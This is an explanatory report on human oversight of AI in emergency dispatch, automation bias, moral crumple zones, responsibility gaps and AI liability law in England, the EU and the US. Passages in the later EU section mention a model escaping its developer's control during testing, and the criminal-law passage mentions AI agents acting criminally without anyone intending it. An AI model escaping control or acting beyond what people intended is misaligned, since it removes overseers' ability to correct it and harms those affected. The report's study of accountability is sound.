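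Dispatchers can also err by ignoring good advice. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first emergency call. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that tested whether Corti's software could help dispatchers recognise more arrests. The software flagged 5,242 calls as possible arrests, and dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of them. Among the flagged calls that were arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

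On its own, the software detected 85 per cent of arrests, against 77.5 per cent for unaided dispatchers, but fewer than one in five of its alerts was correct. Dispatchers who see that many false alarms have good reason to discount them. The test was better than most because it used real calls and real dispatchers, and it gives no sign that they followed the software blindly. They kept control, but the alerts did not measurably help them. The Danish result doesn't show how often Seattle's dispatchers follow their prompts, because those prompts concern a different decision.

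### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest margin of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better, presumably because the person overruled it at the wrong moments.

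The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved systems like today's language models. Later medical trials had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only ordinary resources scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. In a 2025 trial of 92 doctors on how to manage patients, by many of the same researchers, those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those who could not, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 did not do measurably better than GPT-4 alone in either trial.

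This weakens the claim that a human check makes decisions more accurate. It does less to weaken the claim that the check keeps people in control, because these studies measure average accuracy. A commander who slightly lowers average accuracy but stops one disastrous evacuation may be well worth having, and few experiments include errors that serious.

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of running the response to simulated chemical spills in a crowded city. In one, five AI agents wrote a complete plan and the human commander could only accept or reject it. In another, a mixed team of three people and the five agents worked from one shared picture of the incident. Software proposed who should do what, and any of the people could take over or reassign a task. The agents had to give reasons, evidence and a level of confidence with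 each answer. The table gives averages over 20 runs of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Poor or wrong deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% |
| AI only | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% |
| Commander accepts or rejects the AI's plan | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% |
| Mixed team | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% |

The accept-or-reject commanders also reported the heaviest mental workload, 81 out of 100, compared with 68 for people working without AI and 25 for those in the mixed team. In one scenario, a second explosion occurred 28 minutes into the exercise. The agents spent four minutes writing a new 25-step plan, the commander rejected it for lack of context, and the response stalled for eight minutes.

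These results would be striking if they came from real people, but it is unclear whether they did. Melih and colleagues write that they recruited six participants with relevant expertise, but give no details of recruitment or ethical approval. They call the figure illustrating the second explosion a "placeholder". The six participants would have had to repeat the exercise dozens of times, and the paper does not discuss how practice affected their scores. The numbers are best read as illustrating what the designers hoped for.

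The comparison also put human approval at a disadvantage, because a rejected plan sent the agents back to the start, whereas the commander in the Leidos demonstration could revise a plan. In the mixed team, the commander approved the new plan "instantly" because a human specialist had already checked part of it. That could be sensible delegation or another rubber stamp, depending on how well the specialist had checked.

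### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves advice they could not properly assess may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

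One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel made the valve appear closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They received much of the blame, although other people had designed the panel.

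Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen cases, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it has some experimental support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes of cars with shared control. When the driver and the car had both made a mistake, people blamed the driver more. Still, Elish's argument should not excuse an operator who had the time and information to act and didn't.

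Seattle has the conditions for a moral crumple zone. Scoggins told the council that the choice to transfer a call "still rests with the dispatcher". That is true of authority, but it also implies that the dispatcher is at fault if a prompted transfer ends in a death. The dispatcher did not choose the software, decide to leave callers uninformed or remove the limit on ambulance waits. Hogan's estate sued the city and the contractor, so lawyers do not always blame only the nearest employee. Colleagues, reporters and internal investigators may be quicker to blame only the dispatcher.

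### Whether better design can restore control

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from setting it up badly. On this view, an agency that wants real control should change when people see the AI's advice, train them to question it and have a second person review the riskiest decisions. Each of these measures has been studied, and the evidence is more encouraging for the changes to procedure than for training.

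In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they could rely on an AI system, for example by having them decide before seeing its suggestion. In an experiment with 199 participants, people followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when the AI simply gave a suggestion and an explanation, but doing so was still not rare. They also liked the most effective designs least. Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. Combined with explanations, this reduced people's tendency to stick to the AI's first answer, but it would not help when the AI is confident and wrong.

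Training alone looks like a weaker safeguard against bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop.

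The best evidence for staged review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an AI system rated the risk in each scan. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Among about 40,000 women in each group, the AI-supported readers found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for the ordinary readers, and did 44 per cent less reading. Results improved while people kept the final decision, contrary to the average in the meta-analysis. This may not carry over to emergency calls, because radiologists do not have to deal with frightened callers and a screening programme eventually learns which women had cancer.

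Seattle could copy some of this cheaply. Dispatchers could record their own choice before a prompt appears. The department could withhold the prompts on a random share of calls, as the Copenhagen trial did, and compare what happened to the callers. It could also test dispatchers with planted errors on recorded calls, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Without such a test, a low refusal rate could mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it.

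The nurse line provides a second human review of the dispatcher's choice, and in Hogan's case the nurse recognised that she needed an ambulance. But the ambulance order had no deadline, and nobody at the fire department was tracking it. Councilmember Bob Kettle now wants the city to track these waits and consider time standards for them. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins told Beekman that the department had not yet asked.

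## What is meant by a legal gap

Pamela Hogan's estate could sue over her ten-hour wait because a court could apply ordinary negligence rules to the city and its contractor. People often claim that no legal framework assigns liability when an autonomous AI system causes harm in a safety role, meaning a task where a wrong action or a failure to act can injure or kill people. This claim can mean five things, some of which should worry a victim's family much more than others.

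### Five versions of the claim

Suppose an ambulance service lets software rank emergency calls by urgency without a dispatcher approving each ranking. A man calls with a sudden headache and slurred speech. The software ranks the call as minor, the ambulance takes 50 minutes to arrive, and he dies of a stroke.

His family might sue for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Their case could still fail because of immunity, a rule that protects a public body or its staff from legal claims that would otherwise succeed. The table varies the facts so that only one version of the claim is true at a time.

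| What the claim may mean | Facts that make only this version true | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing statute:** no statute deals with such systems | The service was careless, and the family wins under ordinary negligence law | Perhaps none |
| **No liable party:** nobody has to pay | A statute makes careless vendors and services pay, but all of them took reasonable care | Strict liability or a compensation fund |
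| **Unclear defendant:** somebody has to pay, but nobody can say who in advance | A statute makes "the party in control" pay, and no court has decided whether that means the vendor or the service | A test case, or a rule that names one party |
| **No proof:** somebody is liable, but the family cannot show it | A statute makes careless services pay, and this one skipped its safety tests, but no log shows how the software ranked the call | Compulsory logs, or a rule that presumes the link unless the service disproves it |
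| **Immunity:** the law protects the body at fault | A statute covers careless services and the evidence is clear, but another law shields this one from claims because it is a public body | A narrower immunity or a public fund |

A liability gap exists when an injured person has no one to claim compensation from in law, or no realistic way to succeed. This can happen because no party is liable, because the injured person cannot prove the claim, or because the defendant is immune. The lack of a statute does not create a gap by itself, and uncertainty about whom to sue mainly makes a claim slower and more expensive.

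A missing statute may matter little, as the example of England shows. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports its conclusion that victims have remedies in negligence, contract and product liability even without legislation specific to AI. Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms* quotes its view that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply. The Taskforce exists to promote the UK's legal systems for technology, so it has some interest in finding existing law adequate. According to the Law Gazette, the statement acknowledges that courts do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure so far.

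The worry that nobody will have to pay is better founded. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of the draft statement, explains that victims usually bear their own losses unless someone was careless or promised a particular result. The main exception, strict liability for defective products, covers AI built into a physical product but not pure software, so it would not help the family of the man with the stroke.

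The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that meets every standard but injures a baby while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The companies behind the robot could argue that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument might fail, because in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact way the injury happens does not have to be. The parents would still have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which would be hard if the companies had tested the robot thoroughly.

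A defendant can be hard to identify because many organisations contribute to one system. One company may train the model, another supply data, a third build the model into a product and a fourth sell it to the service that uses it. The Law Commission says any or all of them might be liable. A practical place to start is with the user. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, said at its launch: "In the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI".

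CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) quotes the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, as saying that it needs to be easier to prove "what caused AI harm and who should pay for it". These two problems need separate remedies. If a rule made the ambulance service pay for its software's mistakes, the family would know whom to sue but might still be unable to prove that the software had made a mistake.

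Claimants in negligence usually have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If nobody knows why the software ranked the call as minor, the family may struggle to show that better testing would have changed the ranking. Lavy considers this gap more theoretical than real, because courts have resolved hard cases before, such as claims over mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The comparison is imperfect because in many of those cases asbestos was clearly the cause, and the doubt was about which employer had exposed the worker to the fatal fibres. The family would also have to show that a faster ambulance would have saved him, which they would have to do even if no AI were involved. Hogan's estate faced a similar difficulty.

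War provides an example of a victim without a legal claim. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro points out that the US military could sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, while a person whom the weapon wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse". Even if the fault is obvious and the supplier pays the military, the victim receives none of the money.

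### One death and five kinds of accountability

People who complain that nobody answered for a death may have something other than compensation in mind. Suppose the ambulance service's operations manager put the software into use without running the slurred-speech test that the vendor had recommended. The same death could then lead to five separate judgements.

Moral blame depends on what the manager knew and could have done. A manager who skipped the test to save a week deserves more blame than one whose superiors refused to pay for it. Friends, colleagues and the family can all make this judgment without an official having to agree.

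Professional discipline concerns whether someone met the standards of their job. If the man's wife called again and a dispatcher told her to wait without asking about his symptoms, the employer or a licensing body might retrain or suspend the dispatcher. Either could do so even if that call came too late to save him.

To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and many offences require a state of mind such as recklessness. Skipping one test may be careless without being a crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent does something criminal that nobody intended. It argues that there may be no one to hold responsible, because users, developers and deployers each lack complete control over the agent.

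Civil compensation requires less proof. The family generally has to show only that the service's carelessness more likely than not caused the death, and they can claim against the organisation without singling out an employee. A regulator might also fine the service for using inadequately tested software. The fine need not depend on proof that the software killed anyone, and the money would normally go to the state.

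These processes had different results after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Htin reports in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, but the family's settlement did not depend on a conviction. Htin thinks the driver absorbed blame for a failure of the automation, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

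### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have mostly argued about blame. The argument that learning machines create responsibility gaps, harms for which it seems that no person can fairly be blamed, has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
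3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. For those actions, then, nobody is responsible.

Most of the argument for a gap comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with ordinary objects. If a candle burns normally and its owner sets the house on fire, the owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the owner had no control over that. A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower fits neither case. It could leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor during an important meeting even if the manufacturer built it correctly, because it has since changed its own settings and has to make some mistakes to learn.

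In Matthias's view, requiring a human supervisor would not always help, because some of these machines are meant for places where no expert is available. An emergency office with nobody on duty overnight has the same problem.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) adds the fourth step with the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they never encouraged. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but is not mature enough to bear responsibility for them.

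Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines and so must change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow, however, concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because it would be unfair either to the victims or to an officer blamed for something they could not control.

The argument does not fit most current emergency software very well. Few systems in operation learn in real time, according to the review by Liu and colleagues, so an agency can usually test the exact version it will use. Sparrow also accepts that unpredictability alone does not excuse a commander. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, because he or she accepted that risk. Call-ranking software seems closer to artillery than to a child soldier. Planning agents that choose their own intermediate steps are harder to classify, although people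 still set their goals.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people can be blamed for deciding to use the machine. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison against his conclusion. Adults who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow, and someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent. On this view, the manager who skipped the test on slurred speech is still to blame, even if nobody could have predicted this particular ranking.

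The reply is weaker if deploying the software was a good decision. Suppose human dispatchers wrongly rank 5 in every 1,000 stroke calls as minor, and thorough tests show that the software does so in only 2. If the man's case was one of those 2, it is hard to say what the manager should have done differently.

Simpson and Müller largely accept this. They argue that public authorities should set a "tolerance level", which is how reliable a system must be given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If engineers build a bridge to a proper standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, any deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller call the equivalent for machines a "blameworthiness gap". They also concede that Sparrow's kind of gap can exist elsewhere, for example when young children commit a murder that their parents could not have foreseen.

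For weapons, they would require the risk to civilians to be lower than an all-human army poses and as low as the technology allows. A low average risk is not enough to show that the risk is fair. They borrow an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Call-ranking software that was better for most callers but worse for those with strong accents would raise the same objection, and a service that knew about the difference could deserve blame even if the software performed very well on average.

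Another reply is that several people can share the responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels. He argues that the creators of a weapon and their civilian and military superiors can share it in the same way. Ambulance and fire services have similar hierarchies. Shared responsibility seems the most realistic account of the many failures in which a vendor tests too little, a manager hurries and a supervisor neglects an audit. It does not help when everyone acted well, because there is no fault to share.

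A chief could also publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever the software does, or a regulator could assign it to a particular post. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, where Simpson worked on this problem, regulation can create moral responsibilities that would not otherwise exist. Accepting the role voluntarily removes much of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. The chief would then have a real duty to explain, apologise and put things right. But accepting responsibility does not mean that the chief acted badly, so it closes the gap in answerability more convincingly than the gap in blame.

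Nearly twenty years after his original paper, Matthias described the obstacle in more political terms. The Irish Times (2023) reports that he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Paying without blame

The original argument treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the legal problem look harder than it is. Whether blame is fair depends partly on control and foresight, but a legislature can require a company to pay for harm without claiming that it did anything wrong. Simpson and Müller give the example of a drug company that is justified in selling a valuable medicine with a rare side effect, but may still owe compensation to a patient who suffers it. Matthias also notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and that a seller may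 be responsible for failing to warn buyers about the dangers of a learning machine.

An insurer can price cover without knowing why the software made a mistake on a particular call. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software handles 100,000 calls a year and causes two deaths for which nobody deserves blame. If each claim costs $1 million, cover costs $20 a call before the insurer's expenses and profit. Matthias dismisses such statistics as useless for deciding who is responsible, since they cannot guarantee that a machine will not fail. An insurer needs them to set a premium, although a new system may not have enough of a record to supply them.

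A liability gap can also exist without a responsibility gap. If a manager skipped a test and the emergency service is immune from liability, everyone may agree on whom to blame while the victim's family receives nothing. Changing the immunity would help the family, whereas more philosophical work on control would not.

Relatives may be owed more than compensation. Sparrow argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Hogan's estate settled without getting such an answer from a court. Some families also want punishment. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites John Danaher's work on "retribution gaps", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a suitable target. If everyone involved acted well, punishing any of them would be unfair. The ambulance service could still tell the family how often it had expected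 the software to be wrong, why it had accepted that risk and what it has changed since the man died.

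## Who is liable under general law

An injured person's chances of compensation from the private companies behind an AI system depend heavily on where the harm happens. English courts would mostly ask whether somebody was careless. The European Union is making software companies liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. In the United States, the rules differ from state to state.

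A homeowner pays a private company to monitor the smoke alarms in a house. When an alarm sounds, the company's AI asks the fire department to send a crew and then phones the house. If it judges the alarm to be false, it cancels the request without an employee's approval. One night, while the homeowner is out, a smart speaker in the kitchen answers the call while the television is on. The AI mistakes an actor saying "everything's fine" for the homeowner and cancels the request. The crew turns back, and a lodger asleep upstairs suffers severe burns. The company had bought the software from a vendor, which had built it on another firm's general-purpose language model. Neither the company nor the vendor had tested the software with a television in the background.

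### Carelessness in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it to describe existing law, and it does not bind courts. In Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, one of the firm's lawyers describes the statement's core theme as rejecting the idea "that AI has created a legal vacuum". SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce accepted in January that, without an AI-specific regime, it was unclear whether a victim could claim, and from whom.

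Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes among the firms in a supply chain. The homeowner can sue the alarm company if it broke their contract. The lodger has no contract with any of the firms and must rely on negligence, which means showing that a firm owed the lodger a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm.

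The alarm company is the obvious defendant. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafting, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* the Taskforce's view that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Television is an ordinary household noise, so a company that lets software turn back fire engines should probably have tested for it. The company might reply that English law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. The lodger's lawyers would answer that the company had taken on the job of protecting people in the house and had stopped a crew already on its way.

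The vendor may also be liable, because the Taskforce thinks that developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the statement's example of a tool that reads medical scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The case against the alarm vendor seems stronger, since nobody checks the AI's decision before it takes effect. A claim against the maker of the general-purpose model is less promising, because the maker could not easily foresee or test every use. This leaves the vendor in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", where it may have to pay for a fault that began in the model and be unable to recover the money from the model's maker.

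Both the company and the vendor might argue that the AI made its own decision. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Anyone could foresee that software with the power to cancel fire calls would sometimes cancel a real one, even though nobody could have predicted the actor's line. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the Taskforce's comparison of AI with a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. The comparison works less well for agents that set their own intermediate tasks. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers of more autonomous AI liable without developing the law.

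Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. The Taskforce concludes that this rule does not apply to the AI, because the AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. But if an employee had carelessly switched off a safeguard, the company would be vicariously liable.

Some organisations also owe duties that they cannot pass on. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic tool may have to compensate the patient even if it was not negligent, and then try to recover the money from the developer. It is doubtful that an alarm company owes a lodger such a duty, since the Taskforce's examples involve closer relationships, such as those between hospitals and patients or employers and staff.

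A company could also be liable for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that could have detected a cancer. The test is whether a competent member of the profession would have used it, so the answer will change as tools improve and spread. A similar argument could apply to alarm monitoring, although it is not a traditional profession. If most good alarm services had software that reliably distinguished fires from burnt toast, a company that relied on overworked staff might struggle to defend itself against a claim over a missed fire. That claim would be much weaker while few companies used such software.

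### Proof, and the gap for software

The alarm company may have kept no recording of the call. English courts can interpret the evidence in the claimant's favour when the defendant's own breach of duty made a fact hard to prove. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thinks this could apply where a developer should have made the software record its inputs. Experts could also play television soundtracks to the same version of the software and count how often it cancels a call.

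In *Fairchild*, a case about workers exposed to asbestos, the claimants only had to prove that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of the injury. The Taskforce suggests that courts might take a similar approach if an AI's opacity made it impossible to establish what caused a mistake, but none has done so yet. The lodger would also have to show that the crew would have arrived in time. If the lodger had heard the alarm and gone back to sleep, that carelessness would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

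English strict liability does not cover pure software, so a claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 depends on where the AI runs. If the AI were built into the alarm's control panel, the lodger could claim against the panel's manufacturer by proving that it was defective. Because the AI runs on the company's servers, it is probably not a product. Where the software runs is a poor reason for treating two people with the same burns differently.

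The Law Commission has provisionally proposed to close this gap. *Product liability* proposes a wider definition of "product" that includes AI systems supplied digitally, and a rebuttable presumption of defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so any change in the law is unlikely before 2028.

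The Taskforce excluded public authorities' use of AI from its statement. The statement still uses a National Health Service trust as an example of an organisation with a duty it cannot pass on, so ordinary private law presumably applies to public bodies to some extent. But the statement does not establish who would be liable if the fire department's own software had turned back the crew, and public bodies may have protections that a private alarm company lacks.

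### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats standalone software as a product from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products put on the market after 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed this to after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, so the date the vendor supplied the alarm software could decide the case.

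The directive imposes strict liability on manufacturers. The bill that the German government sent to the Bundestag covers software however the maker supplies it, and includes makers of AI systems. If the fire happened in Germany, the lodger could therefore claim from the vendor without showing that the vendor had skipped a test. The alarm company would not count as a manufacturer merely for using the software, but it would if it sold the system under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains for companies that sell AI agents. The directive also treats a digital service as part of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service. A smoke alarm sold with its monitoring service might meet that description, in which case the lodger could also claim from the alarm's manufacturer.

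The lodger could recover for burns and for psychological harm, which Inside Privacy lists among the directive's additions. The homeowner could claim for the damaged house. A café next door could not claim for a week's trade lost because the police closed the street, since the directive does not cover purely financial losses of this kind.

Strict liability still requires a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong decision does not automatically prove a defect, because even good software makes mistakes. However, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. That should help someone who was injured because an alarm system sent the firefighters away.

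Victims rarely have the technical evidence they need to prove a defect. If the lodger presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. According to Reed Smith, courts must be able to require a company to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable form, so the company may have to organise the files as well as hand them over. The directive also lets courts presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them.

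| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How it could arise after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective | The vendor withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The software lacks a safeguard that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective | The software cancels a call although nobody answered the phone |
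| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | A fire spreads after the software turns back the crew |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the software mistook an actor for the homeowner |

The last of these presumptions matters most for opaque AI, and it may vary between countries. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier for claimants to use. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

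The vendor can defend itself by showing that the software was probably not defective when it went on the market, unless the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the vendor still controlled the software. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This development risk defence requires that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that it surprised the maker, as AI mistakes often do. A few hours of testing with a television on would have revealed this defect. Countries can remove the defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

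### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December.

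Other countries will be late. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

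A country's delay in adopting a directive matters to victims because the directive does not normally create duties for private companies until the country adopts it. If the fire happened in Vienna on 10 December, a court would have to interpret Austria's existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply the new rules directly to the vendor. The lodger might be able to claim from the Austrian state for missing the deadline, but that would require a second lawsuit.

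Within the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland has to implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, but England does not. A lodger in Belfast could therefore gain a strict liability claim over software that a lodger in Liverpool would not have.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The new rules help with claims against the vendor, but a claim that the alarm company used the software carelessly still depends on each country's ordinary law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. It would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI's output. In the fire case, the lodger would still have had to prove that the company was at fault, but might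 not have had to explain exactly how its lack of testing led to the cancelled call.

In 2025, the Commission withdrew the proposal in order to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a reasonable point about preventing harm, but it does not answer the complaint about compensation.

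The Product Liability Directive may also leave a gap during testing. It covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not cover a model that escapes its developer's control before release. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified debate about who should be responsible during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act to cover testing too.

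### What the AI Act requires of emergency systems

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls from people, AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical help or decides which dispatches take priority, and AI that triages emergency patients. Seattle's call software would clearly qualify if a European dispatch centre used it in the same way.

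The private alarm service is harder to classify. Its AI responds to a smoke detector, not to a person calling for help, and the fire department sends the crew. However, the AI requests and cancels the crew, so a court could reasonably decide that it takes part in dispatching. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk label because they do only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, but this AI would have trouble qualifying because it can turn back a fire engine.

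The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every action. An alarm company might comply if an employee could see each cancellation and call the crew back in time, but probably not if the employee reviewed a list of cancellations the next morning.

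The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties for emergency call and dispatch systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that lets dispatch software act without this kind of oversight does not break this part of the Act.

Once the duties apply, breaking them can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The lodger could complain to a regulator and might be entitled to an explanation of the decision, but would still need to sue under national law to receive money. The Act could help indirectly, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the presumption that a product was defective. The postponement therefore affects victims as well as companies, because claimants cannot rely on a breach of these duties for another year.

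### American law, state by state

In the United States, state law governs most claims for personal injury. The lodger could sue the alarm company for negligence with arguments much like those in England, and would again have to show that the company owed a duty to someone who was not its customer. Many alarm contracts let a customer recover only a small sum. New York's highest court considered such a contract in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), in which a human dispatcher had misunderstood a phone call from a Manhattan skyscraper and ignored its fire signals. The court held that the contract could protect the company from claims of ordinary negligence but not of gross negligence, which means reckless indifference to others' rights.

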